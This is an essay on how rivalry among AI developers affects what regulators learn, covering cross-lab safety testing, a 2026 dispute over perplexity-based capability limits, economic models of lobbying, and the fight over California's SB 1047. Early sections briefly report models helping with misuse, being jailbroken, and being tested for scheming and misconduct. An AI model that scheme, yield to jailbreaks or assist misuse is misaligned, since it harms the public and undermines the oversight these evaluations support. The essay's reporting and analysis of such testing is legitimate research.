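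Neither company would probably have published all of this alone. OpenAI would have had little reason to publicize how readily some of its models helped with misuse, and Anthropic had no access to the internal OpenAI tests on which Claude refused so often. But OpenAI already knew some of it. It had reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak than its reasoning models, and had found internally that o3 did well on safety. Dewatripont and Tirole's point about search fits better, because some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI did not usually test, such as whistleblowing.

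Unlike B in the example, which shows only bad news, the companies also reported findings that favoured their rival. Anthropic praised a rival's model over its own. OpenAI at first measured Claude as slightly weaker than its own reasoning models at resisting attempts to get around safeguards, then checked the results by hand and attributed most of the gap to errors by the automatic grader. This candour makes the reports more believable, but the arrangement probably encouraged it. Each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, and each needed the other's consent to test with the safeguards relaxed. Because the exchange depends on goodwill, it might end if one company discovered something really damaging about the other.

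The grader's errors also show that test scores can mislead an official who takes them at face value, even when the results can in principle be checked. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because it had designed almost all the scheming tests to catch its own smaller models. The evidence came late for a regulator that wants to act before release, because the public was already using all the models tested and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out.

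Anthropic later cut off OpenAI's special access in a reportedly unrelated dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Anthropic was still testing rivals in summer 2026, when it ran simulations designed to provoke misconduct in models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as well as in its own.

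### The argument over perplexity

The two companies' exchange in late 2026 was about their own models and how to measure progress. It began on November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that developers normally keep secret.

The figures concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers then test it on text it hasn't seen. The model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Researchers also call this "log-perplexity". A lower loss means better predictions. In natural logarithms, the usual convention, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 0.99, and raising that probability to 47% would reduce the loss to about 0.76.

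*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7.

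Outsiders learned from this straight away. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. At the faster rate, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the curve might result from how OpenAI measured the loss.

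On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The same day, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its own scores (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already thanked OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did".

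Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, "responding in kind", and gave three objections to a limit based on loss. Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for good results. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another problem raised in the reply, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

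Kaplan supported the first objection with numbers. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 137 to o3's 149. Three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss score 130, 133 and 140. A regulator that had written OpenAI's measure into a rule would have missed most of these differences.

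This is close to what the theory of competing sources predicts. A rival with the necessary expertise showed what one company's proposal left out, partly by using that company's own figures. Kaplan mainly contributed the figures, since others had already raised the objection. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki had named the same weakness. Mowshowitz had also raised it before Kaplan did.

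Anthropic may also have stood to benefit from its objections. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. A naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Even if that influenced Anthropic, Kaplan could still be right, and a regulator can check by testing whether GPT-4o or o3 is more capable.

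The regulator cannot do the same with the loss figures, because outsiders cannot yet verify them. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so an outsider can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Kaplan's essay mentions outside checks but neither of OpenAI's does. In an earlier post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had promised to give independent evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Until someone outside the companies can rerun the tests, the regulator has to rely on the figures the two companies report.

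Some of the most useful information came out incidentally. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, and that the one from November scored well above the company's best public model. It also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, as saying that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. California's 2025 law uses that number to define a frontier model, so a regulator that relied on this definition might overlook some of the most capable models in the world.

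It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic would have published if OpenAI hadn't published first. Kaplan's phrase "responding in kind" suggests that OpenAI's example mattered, and Anthropic's silence was more conspicuous once OpenAI had published. This resembles the safety-score case, in which each disclosure makes it harder for the next company to say nothing. But Anthropic had already published other measurements of its own, and both companies were trying to win support for limits on AI development.

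Rivalry also gives developers a reason to keep evidence from the public. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, and published them anyway. Anthropic made the opposite choice a few weeks earlier, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep out details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's staff had still seen the evidence, and METR could publish its broad conclusions. A regulator might see such evidence too, if it had the power to demand it and could keep it secret.

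## Why more competitors can leave a regulator knowing less

Milgrom and Roberts' case for rivalry depends on evidence that a regulator can check. An AGI regulator could not check some of what it would most want to know. Test records can't show in advance what a new system will do to jobs or politics over ten years, so companies can offer only unverifiable opinions, which economists call cheap talk.

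Cheap talk can still be informative, because a speaker who wants the same thing as the listener has no reason to lie. In Crawford and Sobel's classic 1982 model, an expert whose interests only partly match the listener's can convey a rough range, such as "low" or "high", but not an exact figure. Later economists found that several competing experts can sometimes reveal everything even though their interests differ from the listener's, according to the literature review in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021). But in Callander and Li's model in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (2024), the regulator learns less from companies when more of them compete for the market a new technology creates.

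### One incumbent and its challengers

In the model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology that n firms would use. One firm, the incumbent, already controls the market and profits from its existing product. The others, the entrants, earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology. If it does, every firm releases a new product, and the firm with the best one takes the whole market.

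The firms know how good each new product would be, but the regulator does not. The regulator wants the winning product to be as good as possible, whoever makes it, and counts an extra penalty if that product is bad enough to be harmful. Each firm can recommend approval, recommend refusal or say nothing, but it can't prove anything to the regulator.

An entrant that would win recommends approval no matter how bad its product is, because even a poor product earns more than nothing. The regulator learns which firm would win but not whether the public would benefit. The other entrants gain nothing either way, and Callander and Li assume they stay silent.

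Because the incumbent has an existing profit to protect, it recommends approval only if it would win the new market with a better product than its old one. The regulator can believe this recommendation, because in the model a better product is more profitable for the incumbent and better for the public. But the incumbent also opposes every technology that would let an entrant displace it, however good, so its opposition is much less informative than its support.

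If there are no entrants, the incumbent has no competitors to fear, so it recommends the technology exactly when it is an improvement, and the regulator always makes the right decision.

### What the regulator misses as firms enter

Suppose each firm's new product independently has a 50% chance of being better than the existing one, and each firm is equally likely to have the best. At least one new product is better unless all n fall short, so the chance that approval would be beneficial is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The incumbent has the best product in only 1/n of these cases. It therefore recommends approval with probability

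(1/n) × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

| Firms | Approval would be beneficial | Incumbent recommends approval | Benefit missed if the regulator waits for the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% | 78% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 90% |

A cautious regulator that approves only when the incumbent recommends it would be better off with no entrants at all. Callander and Li point out that this reverses a well-known argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He held that entrants have more incentive to innovate because they have no existing profits to lose, but in a regulated market the regulator can't trust them for the same reason.

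The ten-firm figure applies only if the regulator is very cautious. It refuses by default only if the penalty for harm, multiplied by the chance of harm, outweighs the expected improvement. Any harmful product is also worse than the existing one, so with ten firms the chance that the best product is harmful is at most 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The penalty would therefore have to be at least 1,024 times the expected improvement, compared with four times for two firms. A penalty that large is far-fetched for most consumer products, though perhaps not for AGI if the harm is a permanent loss of human control.

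The 1 in 1,024 figure also holds only if the products fail independently. Callander and Li acknowledge that the risk of harm may remain, however many firms compete, if the firms share some uncertainty about the technology. Ten developers that train similar models in similar ways could all have the same flaw, and a regulator could then reasonably refuse by default even if the penalty were much smaller.

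The result also depends on the losing firms staying silent. With three or more firms, the model has another equilibrium in which all of them recommend whatever is best for the public. The regulator can ignore any single firm that disagrees with the rest, so no firm gains by lying. Callander and Li set this equilibrium aside because it requires firms that would lose anyway to lobby without benefiting. That assumption is reasonable for most lobbying, but AI developers sometimes have other reasons to speak, such as their reputation for safety. If enough of them did, additional firms would not necessarily leave the regulator knowing less.

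### When approval is the default

A less cautious regulator, or one that faces enough competing firms, will approve the technology unless it hears bad news. It can get this news only when no entrant recommends approval. The entrants' silence then shows that the incumbent would win, and the incumbent's opposition shows that its new product would be worse than its old one, so the regulator refuses. If any entrant recommends approval, the regulator approves the technology despite the incumbent's objections.

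This regulator stops a bad technology only when the incumbent would have won with it, which happens half the time with two firms and a tenth of the time with ten. In the example with independent products, this hardly matters because bad technologies quickly become rare as firms are added. The regulator approves one 12.5% of the time with two firms and less than 0.1% of the time with ten. But if a shared flaw makes every new product worse than the existing one 30% of the time, the regulator approves a bad technology 15% of the time with two firms, 24% with five and 27% with ten.

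Callander and Li illustrate the two kinds of error with nuclear power and OxyContin. No new nuclear plants began construction in the United States between 1977 and 2013, which they blame on overly restrictive rules. OxyContin passed its clinical trials and later played a central role in the opioid epidemic. Neither case tests whether the number of competing firms affected the outcome.

In the model, the regulator errs because it lacks information, not because it has been captured. Any recommendation that changes its decision improves it, so the regulator errs only when it does what it would have done without advice. A refusal that protects the incumbent doesn't meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, because the industry's influence didn't cause it, though it may look like capture to an outsider. Callander and Li make an exception for officials who are more cautious than the public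 would want, perhaps to protect their careers. They would call that capture, although the cause would be the officials' own fears.

### RCA and FM radio

The main historical example in Callander and Li is FM radio, which Edwin Armstrong patented in 1933 and which greatly reduced static. The incumbent was the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), whose subsidiary NBC ran AM networks. In their account, RCA told the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with AM radio and with television, which was then new. The commission couldn't test these claims and imposed restrictions that delayed FM for well over a decade. RCA was able to profit from FM when it finally reached the market.

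*Rainbow in the Sky* (Slotten, 1996) gives a more complicated history. In 1936, an RCA official who had recently been the commission's chief engineer testified about high frequencies without mentioning the company's extensive FM tests. In 1940, Armstrong gave the commission RCA's confidential reports on those tests. The reports helped persuade the chairman, who also wanted to limit RCA's power, to give FM 40 channels. An outsider did influence the regulator, then, but with documents rather than cheap talk. The official's move to RCA also makes it harder to rule out capture.

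The commission's most damaging decision was to move FM to higher frequencies in 1945, which made the existing equipment obsolete. RCA and NBC formally opposed the move. FM's supporters suspected that RCA executives privately wanted it, but Slotten found no evidence of this. CBS, which was trying to develop a different television system from RCA's, was an important supporter of the move. FM's audience did not overtake AM's until after 1979. RCA had the motive that an incumbent has in the model, but the commission did not simply follow its advice.

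### Three partial remedies

Callander and Li's first remedy is to give the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology. An incumbent that expects an entrant to displace it afterwards will still recommend approval if

new profit × (1 − δ^τ) > existing profit,

where τ is the length of the monopoly in years and δ is the value today of a dollar received next year. If δ is 0.8, five years of protection is enough only if the new product is at least 49% more profitable than the old one. Ten years is enough if it is 12% more profitable. The regulator doesn't know how profitable the product would be, so it has to guess how much protection to offer, and every extra year keeps better products off the market. Callander and Li compare the arrangement to a patent, except that it rewards the firm that lost the race.

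The second remedy is to open the existing market to the entrants. Whichever firm wins that market has a profit to protect, and the regulator can believe it instead of the incumbent. This works best if the firm with the best current product is also likely to have the best new one. Otherwise the new leader fears being displaced, just as the old one did.

The third is to let the incumbent buy the entrant with the best product. The incumbent then gains from any real improvement, so it recommends it. In the ten-firm example, the chance of approval rises from 10% to 99.9%. But an entrant that can't persuade the regulator has no bargaining power, and in the model it sells for nothing. Callander and Li concede that this would destroy its incentive to innovate. Takeovers among frontier developers would also leave fewer, larger companies, which on Olson's argument would find it easier to lobby together.

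### How well the model fits AI

Callander and Li present AI as the clearest case for their model. Callander repeats the result in his 2025 chapter, despite his hopes for a politically divided industry. As evidence that AI companies may mislead officials, Callander and Li cite the 2023 statement by OpenAI's board that its chief executive was "not consistently candid". The complaint was about his candor with the board, so it is weak evidence about what companies tell regulators.

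It is hard to identify a single incumbent in AI. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's market share at about 79%, Google Gemini's at 12% and Claude's at under 1%. But the payments company Ramp reports in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that 34.4% of its business customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. Ramp's figures show how many businesses pay each developer, not how much they spend, and they come mostly from American companies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026).

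If the decision were about AGI, every developer with profitable products would have something to lose. Callander and Li expect a regulator to find more firms believable in such a market, but each firm would judge the technology by its own prospects, so their advice would be harder to combine. However, a developer whose investors are paying mainly for future systems has little stake in the present market and may want approval as much as any entrant does. If all the leading developers were in that position, the regulator could not believe any of them.

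No single developer has taken the whole market so far. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier, though some may be trying out a second supplier before they settle on one. Cohen and colleagues found that when one company launched a major model, its rivals' user numbers grew too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measured concentration in the market for running language models with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the difference between two equal firms and five. AGI could still be closer to winner-take-all if the first company to build it could use it to improve its technology faster than anyone else.

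For AI, the least safe assumption seems to be that whatever earns the incumbent more is also better for the public. A dangerous model could be very profitable if most of the damage fell on other people. Callander and Li consider a milder version of this problem, in which the firms themselves are unsure how the technology will turn out. The incumbent may then recommend a gamble that looks good on average but that the regulator would refuse because of the chance of disaster. Developers are unsure what AGI would do, so even an established company's recommendation would deserve less trust than the regulator gives it in the basic model.

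The model also concerns approving a technology for everyone. A regulator that licenses AI models one at a time would hear from developers with opposed interests, but if nobody could check their claims, it would learn as little from a rival's warning as from the applicant's reassurance.

A regulator can check the answers to many questions about AI, though. Callander and Li say that their model doesn't apply where firms can supply hard information, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for willingness to help with misuse. Claims that are hard to fake can help too, as Sanchirico argued. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies two sources with opposite biases that lose more from bigger lies, for instance through damaged reputations or legal penalties. Adding the second source helps the decision maker if that source would lose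 enough by lying. As in Milgrom and Roberts' work, though, a very sceptical decision maker may need only one source, and in this model it can even do better without the second.

A regulator could also test the technology before deciding whether to allow its wide release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to release or withdraw the system. In their model this gives the best outcome for society, even though the regulator can't observe what developers expect. But Callander and Li had in mind technologies that are hard to contain once released, and OxyContin passed its trials and still did great harm when millions of people had access to it. A trial would be better at showing how an AI system behaves with a few thousand users than what happens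 once every company and government has one.

Finally, the model's regulator can say no, but it is unclear whether American officials have that power. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that in July 2026 it was still uncertain whether the federal review of new AI models would be truly voluntary. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the unpublished framework as a licensing system in practice, with no public answer on which models it covered. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

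The model's prediction of too many refusals therefore applies mainly to a future AGI regulator with a strict licensing power. Where developers can release AI systems unless somebody stops them, a regulator that knew just as little would let dangerous ones through. An agency that couldn't stop a release at all would be worse off than either regulator in the model, because it couldn't act even on a warning it believed.

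## What studies of other industries show about united and divided business

The frontier developers have lobbied for only a few years, which is too short a time for reliable statistics on whether they do better united or divided. Researchers have much more data on older industries. Some have counted what companies spend on influence, which measures effort, and others have checked whether policy moved the way companies wanted, which measures success. Neither measure is enough to show capture, which also depends on whether the public loses.

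### Why competitors may have less to lobby for

Olson thought industries with many firms lobby too little because each firm leaves the work to the others. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, give a second reason, which they call rent dissipation. A rent is the extra profit firms get from a favourable policy. Competing firms lose part of it by undercutting each other, so the policy is worth less to them than to a monopolist, even if each pays its full share of the lobbying costs.

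Their theory uses a standard economic model in which firms sell identical products and choose how much to produce. A policy that increases demand for an industry's products, such as a tariff on foreign competitors, adds 4n/(n + 1)² times as much to the combined profit of n equal firms as it would to a monopolist's profit. For a tariff worth $100 million to a monopolist, the industry's gains are as follows.

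| Firms | Industry's total gain | Each firm's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $89 million | $44 million |
| 5 | $56 million | $11 million |
| 10 | $33 million | $3.3 million |
| 100 | $3.9 million | $39,000 |

If the total stayed at $100 million, each of five firms would gain $20 million. Competition between them reduces that to $11 million. A merger therefore makes lobbying more worthwhile, because fewer firms share the gain and they lose less of it to competition.

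The same reasoning applies to a tax on each sale, which hurts competing firms less than it would hurt a monopolist. But many requirements of AI safety laws, such as audits and safety plans, cost roughly the same however much a developer sells. In this model, firms can't pass such costs on to customers, so rent dissipation gives developers little reason to stay out of a fight over safety rules.

The prediction also depends on the policy helping every firm alike. The earlier version of *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2021) also models favours that help one firm at its rival's expense, such as preferential treatment in government purchasing. Each firm then lobbies partly to stop the other from getting ahead, so a merger can reduce total lobbying by ending that contest. AI developers have reasons to lobby for both kinds of policy, since they may all want light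 rules but also compete for government contracts.

### What companies spent after they merged

Cowgill and colleagues tested their theory on more than 15,000 companies that filed public accounts in the United States between 1999 and 2017. They matched merger records with federal lobbying reports and donations from corporate political action committees. Most companies were politically inactive, and even after the researchers grouped companies that later merged, 84% of the groups never lobbied the federal government.

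Their first method, a panel event study, follows the same companies over time. It treats companies that eventually merge as one unit from the start, so that their combined lobbying before the merger can be compared with the new company's lobbying afterward. For example, two companies might each spend $150,000 on lobbying every six months, then merge and spend $370,000. If similar companies that didn't merge kept their spending flat, the researchers would attribute the extra $70,000 to the merger. They also adjusted for revenue, industry trends and the election cycle.

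By this method, the average merger increased lobbying spending by about $140,000 a year. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign that spending rose in the six months before a merger, as it might have if companies were lobbying to get the merger approved. A bigger worry is that something else, such as a change of strategy, led companies both to merge and to lobby more.

The second method, a differential exposure design, is meant to address this. Mergers come in waves, and each wave affects some industries more than others. A company that earned most of its revenue in an industry with many mergers was more likely to merge, regardless of what was happening inside the company. The researchers predicted mergers from these waves and each company's initial mix of industries, then used only the predicted variation in mergers to estimate the effect on lobbying.

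This method gave a larger increase, about $300,000 a year, perhaps because it mostly picks up large companies. It is also imperfect, because a new technology or a change in the law can set off a wave of mergers and give every company in the industry a new reason to lobby.

In the panel event study, an industry's trade associations also spent an extra $154,000 to $209,000 on lobbying every six months for each merger in the industry. So the merged companies did not simply take over work the associations had been doing. Campaign donations were roughly $8,000 a year higher per merger, but this evidence was weaker and not always statistically significant.

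These results support the view that fewer, larger firms put more effort into politics, though Cowgill and colleagues call them "far from conclusive". They also note that earlier research found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. A merger removes a competitor and a possible dissenter at the same time, so the data can't show how much each loss contributed to the increase.

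The researchers also did not measure what the money bought. In the earlier version, Cowgill and colleagues warn that their model cannot show whether the public gains or loses. An industry could lobby for a tariff that raises prices, or for the enforcement of safety rules that make customers trust its products.

### United business and public attention

Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, studied when business got its way in American lawmaking since the Second World War. He used the positions of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies from many industries, to identify issues on which business was united. He found that united business lost in Congress unless the public was on its side.

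Smith attributes this to the kind of issue that unites companies. Tax rates, air pollution and product liability affect many businesses at once and get the most media attention. Voters learn where their representatives stand, so representatives have a strong reason to follow public opinion. On this account, business gains most when it works with think tanks and similar organisations to change public opinion. That fits the interviews by Wei and colleagues, in which experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence.

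When united businesses lose, the cause may be publicity rather than unity itself. A proposal that threatens thousands of companies is likely both to unite them and to make the news. The same companies might do very well if they were united on an issue that got no publicity.

This limits how much Smith's finding could reassure an AGI regulator. He studied agreement across much of American business, whereas five developers could agree on the technical definition of a "frontier model" without most voters hearing about it. A public fight over whether to license AGI would be much closer to the cases he studied. Smith's measure of success is closer to the public interest than lobbying budgets are, because it takes account of what voters wanted, but voters can be wrong about a technical subject and support a bad law.

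### Competing comments on federal rules

Agencies make many technical decisions, usually with less publicity than a vote in Congress gets. An American agency normally publishes a draft rule, invites comments and then issues a final version. Several studies, including Amy McKay and Susan Webb Yackee's 2007 article on competing interest groups, used a sample of 40 rules from four federal agencies, with almost 1,500 comments. Coders read the comments and identified what had changed between the draft and final rules.

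In *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, a review of this work, Yackee (2019) reports that rules tended to move in the direction that the comments favoured, and that specific requests from interest groups often appeared in the final text. Some research also suggests that business has more influence when no other kind of participant opposes it. Yackee cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean business has captured the agencies. Companies often bring specialised knowledge, and an agency may change a rule because a company has pointed out a real mistake.

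*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), a later study, dealt more directly with conflict between lobbyists. It examined more than 1,500 rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviewed between 2005 and mid-2011. This review comes after the public comments and shortly before a rule becomes final. Haeder and Yackee used software to compare each rule's text before and after the review, ignoring trivial changes such as punctuation. Their statistical model also accounted for lobbyists choosing which rules to lobby on.

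They reasoned that White House officials treat lobbying as a signal of how much trouble a rule will cause. Officials can please everyone who lobbies by making a change they all want, but when rivals want opposite changes, any concession to one side angers the other, so officials have more reason to leave the rule alone.

Haeder and Yackee found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This suggests that opposition matters, but the businesses that lobbied were not necessarily united. Two competing companies might have visited the White House to ask for opposite things. A large change to a rule's text also isn't necessarily the change that a lobbyist wanted.

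If this reasoning is right, disagreement among developers would help to preserve whatever rule an AGI regulator had already drafted, whether strict or weak. The bills that would create a new AI regulator place it in the Commerce Department, so its rules would probably go through a similar review.

Studies of comments on published drafts also miss the influence that companies have earlier. Yackee describes research on 36 Department of Transportation rules, which found that people who commented before a draft existed seemed to shape its content and sometimes to block rules they didn't want. Many conversations at that stage are off the public record. Technical complexity can also narrow the debate. Yackee reports that Pagliari and Young found fewer kinds of participants took part in writing financial rules as the rules became more complex. Rules for AGI are likely to be very complex, so the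 only well-informed opposition to a developer might come from another developer.

### Ninety-eight fights in Washington

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) used a broader sample in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, randomly selecting 98 issues on which interest groups were active and following them from 1999 to 2002. They sorted the people and organisations involved into "sides" that shared a policy goal. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, there were 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, or about ten advocates to a side.

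Sorting by goal avoids the assumption that all businesses want the same thing. Companies often opposed each other, and some joined citizen groups. Business groups had more money and more lobbyists than other groups, but these advantages had little relation to who won. This is a good reason not to treat the extra spending after a merger as extra success.

*Lobbying and policy change* reports that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Defenders of existing policy usually had an easy time and often didn't need to mobilise. When policy did change, the change could be drastic. After years of little movement, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulphur allowed in gasoline by 90%, which required new equipment. According to the Cato Institute review, the cut also bankrupted many small refineries in the western states.

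Opposition still made a difference. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, who include members of the same research team, conclude that business can get what it wants when nobody opposes it or when its opponents can't afford to fight every battle. Citizen groups without opposition did less well. A frontier developer could afford to fight more battles than most citizen groups, in Congress and at several agencies at once. But the finding is about opponents in general, so it doesn't show how much difference a competitor makes compared with a trade union or an environmental group.

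Competitors may also stop opposing each other. *Interest group competition and coalition formation* draws on interviews with lobbyists about six issues in Congress over the same years. It treats conflict as a choice in which lobbyists with competing interests weigh what their members and friendly legislators want against the resources they would gain by working together. Two developers that start on opposite sides of a bill may therefore end up supporting a compromise that doesn't necessarily serve the public. For example, they could agree to remove whatever was expensive for either of them.

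### From many firms to about five

Outside AI, there is more direct evidence that opposition holds business back than that concentration makes it stronger, because the evidence on opposition concerns what happened to policy and not just what companies spent. That evidence is also less specific, since none of these studies isolates the case that matters most for AI, in which one leading company opposes its closest competitors while everything else stays the same.

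The dollar figures from the merger study don't apply well to frontier AI developers, because most companies in the sample never lobbied and these developers already do. An extra $300,000 a year would hardly matter in an industry where a single super PAC has raised more than $100 million. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold. Cowgill and colleagues found larger increases when the merging companies were large and when they were in the same industry, and both would be true of a merger between frontier developers.

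Disagreement may also be easier to see in an industry with few firms. Cowgill and colleagues cite research by Bombardini and Trebbi, who found that firms in concentrated industries are more likely to lobby individually, while firms in competitive industries rely more on trade associations. If AI follows this pattern, officials will hear directly from developers more often, and an association's position will be less likely to hide a developer's disagreement.

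In a large industry, officials can dismiss one company's support for a rule as peculiar to its business, but they would find it harder to dismiss the support of one of five frontier developers. The studies of federal rules cover many kinds of industries, so they may understate how much influence a dissenting developer could have.

However, even when an industry has only five leading developers, many more groups take part in its political contests. The issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied averaged about 23 advocates each. Investors, chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that use AI all have a stake in the rules, and they can keep lobbying against a bill after one developer has endorsed it. And if the developers settle their differences before a bill or a draft rule is published, officials may never learn what they were.

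## What the developers' public disagreement told California

In 2024, the main AI developers wrote to the same few California officials about the same bill and contradicted one another. This came close to being a case that research on older industries lacks, in which a leading company disagrees with its closest competitors.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and assess before release whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an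 unreasonable risk and required them to hire an outside auditor. If a model did serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

### Where the developers stood

In June 2024, Meta's Rob Sherman told Wiener that the bill required companies to meet standards that didn't exist, because there were no benchmarks for the safety testing it called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, which gives its Llama models away, also argued that developers would be less willing to do this if the law made them responsible for whatever others did with their code. Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of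 the world's least favourable places to develop AI.

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as written but listed changes that would win its support. Under its alternative, companies would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act mostly against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, or lied about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic called this last rule the core of its proposal.

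Legislators made some of these changes on August 15. Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

OpenAI announced its opposition on the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that risks such as biological weapons are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states would dilute this expertise by competing for the same scarce people. It proposed no amendments. But it accepted a role for states on narrower subjects such as deepfakes, and that month it backed another California bill, on labelling AI-generated content.

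Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said on August 26 that it was a tough call but California should probably pass SB 1047. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* suggested that his motives could be more complicated than a wish for regulation, since his own AI work had often had fewer safeguards than his rivals'. Some employees also disagreed with their employers and signed a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

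### Which claims officials could check

The easiest claims to check were about the bill's scope. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Officials could see from the text, without a developer's help, that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million and that the criminal penalty was for lying to the state about a model's design or testing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the cost threshold in its 2024 analysis, and Amodei's letter agreed that the bill would largely exempt smaller companies.

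Opponents had a better argument about startups, but officials couldn't settle it by reading the bill. Many startups build on free models and would lose access to new ones if Meta stopped releasing them. Only Meta knew how likely that was, and it had a reason to exaggerate the risk.

Anthropic said that companies like itself could probably manage the burden of the amended bill. It had already applied its own safety policy, which resembled the protocols in the bill, to two major product launches. Meta could still have been right to complain about missing benchmarks, because a developer can run safety tests before the industry has agreed on which tests are good enough. Anthropic itself said that its first attempt to apply its policy had uncovered many ambiguities.

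Officials could have asked each company for its testing budget, staff hours and records. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included any such figures in its letters. Anthropic's statement was believable mainly because Anthropic would have had to bear the cost itself. That reason doesn't hold if, as critics charge, Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its competitors more.

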